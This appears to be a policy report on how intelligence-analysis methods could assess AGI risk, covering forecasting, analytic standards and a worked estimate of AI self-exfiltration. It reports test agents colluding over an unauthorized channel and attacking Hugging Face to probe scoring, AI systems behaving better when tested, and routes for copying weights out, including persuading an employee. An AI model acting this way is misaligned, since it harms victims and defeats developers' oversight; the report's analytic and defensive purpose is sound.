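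The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for one model, so more than four-fifths of the year's expected progress had arrived before the survey ended. The median expert also thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, under a demanding definition, and that if so, this was as likely to happen before 2050 as after.

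Predicting an earlier arrival for AGI may not correct these forecasts, because someone can underestimate test scores and still be right that the last obstacles to AGI will take decades. Sarma and colleagues stress that nobody can check a forecast of AGI's arrival until it arrives, and that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not transfer to vague ones. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' knowledge of how to forecast.

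AGI forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasts can change quickly, too. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They may simply be responding honestly to fast-arriving evidence, but such changes give a government little to plan around.

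An unusual limitation of the RAND review is that language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its text. The human authors checked and revised it, correcting false citations and overconfident claims. They saw no consistent bias but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. Readers can easily check the main conclusion, that no method of forecasting AGI has a track record, without relying on the models. The authors put more trust in trends that people can measure directly, such as spending and computing power. These trends show where the industry is heading but are little help in judging how dangerous the result will be.

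### What the companies saw, and when

AI companies have by far the best access to their models and can examine them during training, read their logs and stop them. They have also recognized some dangers early, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview only confidentially in April 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face three months later shows that even a company with access to its own AI agents can be slow to discover what they have done. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

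METR published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI was testing its models because it had foreseen that they might be good at hacking, but it had apparently relied on the agents staying isolated. This resembles the failure before September 11, in that the people responsible had recognized the general danger without working through how it might happen.

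An intelligence agency would not necessarily have done better. Investigators of a large, coordinated attack would probably have looked first for a hostile government or a criminal gang, and would not have considered that the attacker was trying to understand a scoring system. OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had gone wrong, and they published their findings within about six weeks of the attack. Outsiders waited years for the Iraq estimate. Still, OpenAI found out about its own agents after the victim did, so it cannot be the only source of warning.

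Commercial interest is the other difficulty. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Sarma and colleagues describe both episodes and note that outside testers often get lower scores than the developers report.

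These companies had an interest in making their models look capable, but they could gain from making them look either safe or dangerous. A company may play down a danger to avoid a delay or a new law, or it may emphasize one because a dangerous model sounds powerful or because strict rules would be harder on smaller competitors. A reader therefore can't correct for a company's bias by raising all its risk estimates by the same amount.

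Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In a controlled trial by METR, experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer to finish their work but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it shows that people who use a system every day can still misjudge what it is doing.

### Intelligence agencies as judges of AGI risk

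The best argument for intelligence agencies is that only they can combine what companies know with what foreign governments are hiding. Forecasters on a public panel cannot find out whether a Chinese laboratory has stolen an American model, or whether Beijing believes it is about to lose the race. Analysts with security clearances might know both. Three of Mitre's five problems depend heavily on other people's intentions, which agencies routinely assess.

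Agencies also have practice with rivals who exaggerate their progress, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or conceal it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. This should make them more careful than most outsiders with a Chinese company's claims. It may help less with a deceptive AI system, since what case officers learn from lying informants may not apply to a neural network. Even with human sources, experience is not always enough, and the informant Curveball fooled analysts who had every reason to be suspicious. Agencies do have one advantage over AI companies, which is that they are not selling the systems they assess.

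However, the agencies have no special knowledge of loss of control, the problem that least resembles their past work. Their sources tell them about foreign governments, while the evidence on loss of control comes mainly from tests and company records. Participants at the Capitol meeting thought the US government as a whole lacked the capacity to deal with more autonomous AI. Hiring engineers could narrow the gap, but the agencies would be competing for them with the companies they had to assess.

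Secrecy also does more harm in judging AGI risk than it did in judging Soviet missiles. Few people outside government had evidence to contribute about the missiles, but many of the people best able to find a mistake in an AGI assessment work at universities and companies, and most of them could not read a classified one. Experts who see a draft may still fail to change it, as happened when the Department of Energy's experts were right about the aluminium tubes but lost the argument, but outside experts who never see the draft cannot challenge it at all.

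The agencies also have a stake in what they conclude. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that they have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models because of the possible security risks. The request is reasonable, but the agencies would have a stronger claim to the work if they found that the risks from AI were mainly foreign threats and cyberattacks. Their director also now leads a task force whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead.

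On balance, the agencies are the best available judges of what rivals are building, what they have stolen and what they fear. They are poorly equipped to judge alone whether an AI system will escape control. Technical bodies that can examine the models and publish their findings are better placed to judge that, although they have no record of estimating the probability of a disaster from test results. If a single official report merges the two questions, readers could trust its claims about control too much because of the agencies' authority on China.

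## What reforms of intelligence analysis have achieved, and how an AGI estimate could use them

After September 11 and the Iraq estimate, Congress and the intelligence agencies adopted several reforms to prevent bad analysis. The drafters of a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on AGI would have to follow most of them. The reforms probably don't bind the Super Intelligence Force's risk study, because they cover analysis by the intelligence agencies, and David Sacks is leading the study with the president's science advisers. Clayton could still ask for the same standards there, so it matters which ones work.

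### The 2004 act and the analytic standards

The reforms began with the U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and required the director to appoint a reviewer of the agencies' finished analysis. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, bars the reviewer from helping to write the papers under review and requires the director to brief Congress on the findings every year.

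The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the detailed rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The version now in use, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes nine standards for how analysts reason and write. Several address errors the agencies had made.

| What the directive requires | An earlier error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, including possible bias | The Iraq estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources" when almost all the reporting on mobile laboratories came from Curveball |
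| State the assumptions that hold an argument together, and what follows if they are wrong | Analysts presumed that Iraq had banned weapons |
| Assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm | Before September 11, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed aircraft as weapons |
| Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones | The judgment on Iraq's nuclear programme nearly reversed between 2000 and 2002 |
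| Tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies | Some later papers left out the State Department's doubts about African uranium |

The standards have lasted, which is some evidence against Betts's expectation that reforms decay. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved them again in June 2023.

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports against the standards. Bishop (2024), who works for one of the agencies, wrote in *Benchmarking Best Practices* that the standards had steadily improved analysis, as measured by these grades. But he also noted that both supporters and many critics think the standards raise the "floor" of analysis and not its "ceiling".

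Better grades show that analysts follow the standards more closely, but they don't measure how often analysts are right. ODNI's scale has a heading for accuracy, but evaluators use it to grade how clearly a report states its judgment. They usually can't know yet whether the judgment is true. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. The paper reports experiments on the first two but leaves the third for later work.

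Grading by one person is unreliable. In an experiment in Australia, fifteen humanities graduates with experience of marking essays used a version of ODNI's scale to grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. A single grader's scores had a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging three graders' scores raised this to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. Leaving out the standard on charts and other visuals improved reliability about as much as doubling the number of graders.

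These graders were not professionals and had trained for only two hours. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* argues that training can substantially improve agreement, so ODNI could probably reduce the disagreement by using several trained evaluators. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, also asked whether and how evaluators should calculate an overall score. If they add up the grades, a report with excellent charts and poor sourcing can score as well as one with poor charts and excellent sourcing, even though poor sourcing, unlike poor charts, helped to cause the Iraq error.

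### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures meant to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Its main steps are:

1. List the possible explanations and the evidence.
2. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, for example from −2 (very inconsistent) to 2 (very consistent).
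3. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations about equally well.
4. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the most likely.

Ignoring the positive ratings can rank a poorly supported explanation above a well-supported one. Suppose four reports strongly support explanation A and a fifth strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher. The rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But a single report rarely refutes a claim about one country's weapons programme.

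Researchers in Britain tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use it. The analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes. They knew how large each tribe was and how common twelve traits were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right answers. Analysts using the technique were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gave no sign that the technique improved accuracy. The man could belong to only one tribe, yet the analysts' four probabilities added up to an average of 177% with the technique and 154% without it.

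*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that the analysts who used the technique were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. In other experiments, the technique did not reduce analysts' tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed.

The technique's one clear benefit was that analysts became much better at recognizing which traits were informative. This did not make their answers more accurate, but the same skill might have stopped the CIA from treating Iraq's rocket explanation for the tubes as evidence of centrifuges. Analysts writing an AGI estimate could ignore the table's final score and use the table to find test results that a safe system and a deceptive one would both produce.

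The British analysts had only about fourteen months' experience on average, and they were given a puzzle to solve. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier tests of the technique assumed perfectly accurate evidence, which analysts seldom have.

Simple arithmetic improved the answers more than the technique did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Random guesses improved by a similar amount with averaging, so much of that gain came from cancelling out extreme answers rather than from any wisdom in the group. Averaging just two or three people gave most of the gain, so any agency could do it easily. Averaging would not help if everyone shared the same mistaken assumption, as analysts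 did about Iraq.

### Red teams and recorded dissent

Agencies use red teams and devil's advocates to expose shared assumptions. A section of the 2004 act covers such exercises under the name "alternative analysis". The evidence that they work is mixed and comes mostly from individual cases. Team B may have been a useful challenge or a form of pressure. On Iraq's aluminum tubes, the contractors who saw only the CIA's material agreed with the CIA, while the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had its own evidence, did not.

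Access to independent evidence therefore seems to matter more than being assigned to disagree. A red team for an AGI estimate would need to test the models itself, or at least read the companies' logs, instead of commenting on a draft. Its members should also sincerely disagree with the draft, since Betts found that colleagues discount objections from someone who has to make them. Sincere critics should be easy to find, because AI researchers disagree widely.

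Recorded dissents look better in the cases already described. The State Department was right to doubt that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and John Helgerson was right in 1989 that Gorbachev could lose control. But people remember those dissents because they turned out to be right. Without a count of the wrong ones, nobody can say how much weight a typical dissent deserves.

Dissents in an NIE also come from whole agencies. The officer who argued in December 2002 that nobody should rely on Curveball had no footnote of his own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a procedure that could help people in that position. It is meant for a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, and is modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee there can take a technical objection to a panel of three people, ideally experts in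 the subject from outside the employee's chain of command. In the proposed version, a representative would present the case so the objector could stay anonymous. The panel would have to try to resolve the disagreement, whereas some other government channels only make sure that leaders hear about it.

An intelligence agency could use the same procedure on drafts of an estimate. It would work better for technical questions, such as whether a safety test was sound, than for questions about what the Chinese government intends.

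### Numbers, scores and swings between errors

The evidence for using numerical probabilities is stronger than for most of these remedies. The Canadian analysts, who used numbers, forecast well, while experienced readers of American reports often disagreed about what the words for probability meant. The Canadian study didn't compare analysts who used numbers with those who didn't, so it can't show that numbers made anyone more accurate. But numbers let readers see what the analyst meant and let others check the judgment.

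The scale of probability words in ODNI's directive is too coarse for rare disasters. Its lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%. If the government ought to act on any probability above 2%, it could not decide from that phrase whether to act. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%. Analysts writing about AGI would therefore need to print a number beside the word.

Scoring forecasts could also protect agencies from overreacting to their last mistake. Tetlock and Mellers warned in a 2011 article about "accountability ping-pong", in which overseers punish an agency for missing a threat, so its analysts warn more readily. When that leads to a false alarm, the overseers punish the agency again, and its analysts become more reluctant to warn.

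Suppose an agency looks into 100 suspected dangers, of which 10 are real. It warns of 10, and 5 of those are real, so it has missed 5 real dangers and raised 5 false alarms. After criticism for the misses, it warns of 40, including 9 of the real ones. It now misses only 1 but raises 31 false alarms. Its critics may be satisfied, but its analysts are no better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. They would have improved if they had still warned of 10 and 8 of those had been real.

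The record contains two possible sequences like this, one from the first Soviet bomb to the missile gap and the other from Iraq in 1990 to Iraq in 2002. In the 2002 estimate, the Iraq analysts recalled their earlier error, but the link between the Soviet bomb and the missile gap is only a guess.

Tetlock and Mellers wanted overseers to judge agencies on their accuracy over many forecasts, and to separate arguments about probability from arguments about what matters most. They also suggested that people with opposing views agree in advance on a test that could show who was right. All of this is harder with AGI, because a single dramatic incident could outweigh years of routine scores. Analysts would have a strong reason to exaggerate the next danger after an AI system did serious damage, and a reason to play it down if a warning had led to an expensive pause and nothing happened.

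### Protecting analysts and separating them from builders

None of these methods helps if analysts are afraid to report what they find. ODNI's ombudsman reports to one of the DNI's deputies, and analysts at other agencies must normally complain within their own agency first. U.S. law now also requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis, which might reveal pressure that nobody has reported.

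Curlee thinks that these protections are too weak, because the directive constrains analysts but not the leaders who bury their work, and the DNI can rewrite it. She proposes five changes to the law:

- Congress would write the analytic standards into statute. A director who withdrew a paper or substantially revised it would have to give written reasons to the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents.
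- The ombudsman would have the protections of an inspector general and report directly to the committees.
- The government would have to notify Congress in writing when it removed the chair of the National Intelligence Council (NIC) or one of the council's officers, and the ombudsman would review the removal.
- Any intelligence document released to the public would have to show which office produced it and when.
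- Officials who lost their security clearances could appeal to a panel whose decisions were binding. The government could not revoke clearances as punishment for legally protected acts, or from former officials in bulk.

The proposals respond closely to events in 2025 and 2026. The rule on documents would have exposed the undated CIA note about China, and the rule on removals would have forced someone to explain the dismissal of Michael Collins. But nobody has tested the proposals, and most would only make political pressure more visible. A president could still dismiss the NIC's chair after notifying Congress, and a Congress led by the president's party might do nothing. Curlee doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law, but she hopes to make political pressure harder to apply.

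Pressure could also come from the people building AGI. In the government project that Hastings-Woodhouse imagines, the unit that tracks rivals and plans for crises would be strictly separate from the builders, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. She cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because several of its scientists later came to think that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress were a large part of why it lacked caution.

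Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate the project's risks from those who decide what to do about them. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called for a clear distinction between these two tasks. But it did not recommend fully separate staffs, because they might stop talking. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify full separation, with weekly meetings so that the two groups keep sharing information.

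Separation makes sense where the bias comes from the builders, but it does not remove every bias. A unit that watches China also becomes more important if China seems close to AGI. The United States has no government AGI project, but Clayton's two jobs create a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

### Rewriting a vague judgment

Suppose a draft estimate contained the sentence "Advanced AI systems could pose serious challenges to human control in the coming years." That claim would be hard to prove wrong, because "could" is compatible with almost any outcome and nobody has defined "serious challenges".

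A more useful version might read as follows. The numbers in it and in the rest of this example are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

- Judgment: It is very unlikely (about 8%) that by December 31, 2028, an AI system will copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control without a person's instruction, and that a copy will still be running seven days after the developer tries to shut it down.
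- Confidence: We have low confidence in this figure. We know of no such escape, and tests are better at showing what a system can do than what it would do unobserved.
- Sources: Three of our four main sources rely on test results from the same two companies. We have independently repeated only one of those tests.
- Assumption: Developers will continue to monitor what their systems send over the internet. If they stop, the probability will be higher.
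- Indicators: We would raise the figure if a system completed every step of copying itself in a realistic test, or if a developer found a copy it had not authorized. We would lower it if independent auditors repeatedly failed to get a system past its safeguards.
- Dissent: One agency puts the probability at 16%, because it believes that AI systems often recognize tests and behave better in them.

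The 8% comes from three smaller judgments. The analysts think there is a 50% chance that some system will be able to do this by the end of 2028, a 40% chance that such a system would try, and a 40% chance that the attempt would succeed and last a week:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08

The dissenting agency puts the chance of an attempt at 80% and agrees with the other two figures, which gives an overall chance of 16%. Readers can see that the agencies disagree only about the chance of an attempt, and that better tests of how systems behave unobserved could bring their estimates closer together. If the agencies had used only ODNI's terms, readers would not have seen the disagreement, because 8% and 16% are both "very unlikely".

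The entry on sources matters because technical expertise in advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, as Egan, Michaels and Withers point out in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. If the two companies had made the same mistake in their tests, three of the four sources would be wrong.

The definition leaves out a system that does great harm without copying itself, for example by misusing access that its developer gave it, and an escape that nobody notices. An agency would need several such judgments to cover loss of control, and could add forecasts for the next few months to check its calibration. But good scores on those forecasts would not prove that the 8% was right, since forecasters' short-term accuracy has had almost no connection with their views on long-term AI risk.

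### From the judgment to a warning system

The four steps that US intelligence developed against surprise attack turn the judgment into work for particular people.

1. Work out how it could happen. The system would need a way onto the internet, somewhere to run, and a copy of its weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make the model work. Moving the weights may be the hardest part, because the files for a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more. The difficulty is comparable to the September 11 plotters' need for a pilot.
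2. List the signs. They could include large unexplained transfers of data, logins with passwords that nobody issued, and AI agents exchanging messages through a channel that nobody set up, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Ask someone to look for them. Most of the signs would appear in the records of AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power. Egan and colleagues recommend that officials prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and that Congress protect whistleblowers. Spies could look for similar signs at foreign laboratories.
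4. Adopt defences. A developer could limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold a model's weights. At one gigabyte an hour, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 42 days, which would give the developer time to notice. The government could also hold regular exercises with companies to practise shutting down an escaped system.

An agency can do all of this without settling whether the probability is 8% or 16%. The main weakness is in the first step, because a capable system might find a route that no analyst had considered. For instance, it might persuade an employee to copy the weights onto a hard drive and carry it out of the building, which a limit on data leaving over the network would not prevent.

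### Where the method stops helping

To apply the warning threshold, F / (F + M), a government has to compare the losses from a false alarm (F) and a miss (M). An escaped system might do little damage, so the government also needs the probability that an escape would become a catastrophe. The table multiplies that probability by the two agencies' estimates of the probability of an escape.

| Chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe, main estimate (8%) | Probability of catastrophe, dissent (16%) |
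|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.016% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |

With a threshold of 1%, the dissent changes the decision only in the middle row. Both agencies' figures are too low to justify a warning in the top row and high enough in the bottom row. The argument about what an escape would lead to matters far more than the agencies' disagreement about how likely one is. It is also much harder to settle, because there are no past escapes to count and a government can't stage one to find out.

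People also disagree about how bad each outcome would be. If the proposed response is a halt to American AI development, someone who thinks that falling behind China would be as bad as losing control of AI would set F equal to M. The threshold would then be 50%, and no figure in the table comes close to that. Someone who thinks that human extinction would be a million times worse than a delay would get a threshold of about one in a million, which every figure in the table exceeds. These two people could agree on all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions because they value the outcomes differently, so more intelligence would not settle their disagreement.

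The rule is more useful for responses that do little harm themselves. If limiting the flow of data did one ten-thousandth as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold would be about 0.01%, and every figure in the table except the lowest would justify it. People who disagree about AGI could support such a measure for different reasons. For a halt, analysts could show leaders the whole table and let them say which row they believe and how much harm they think each error would do.
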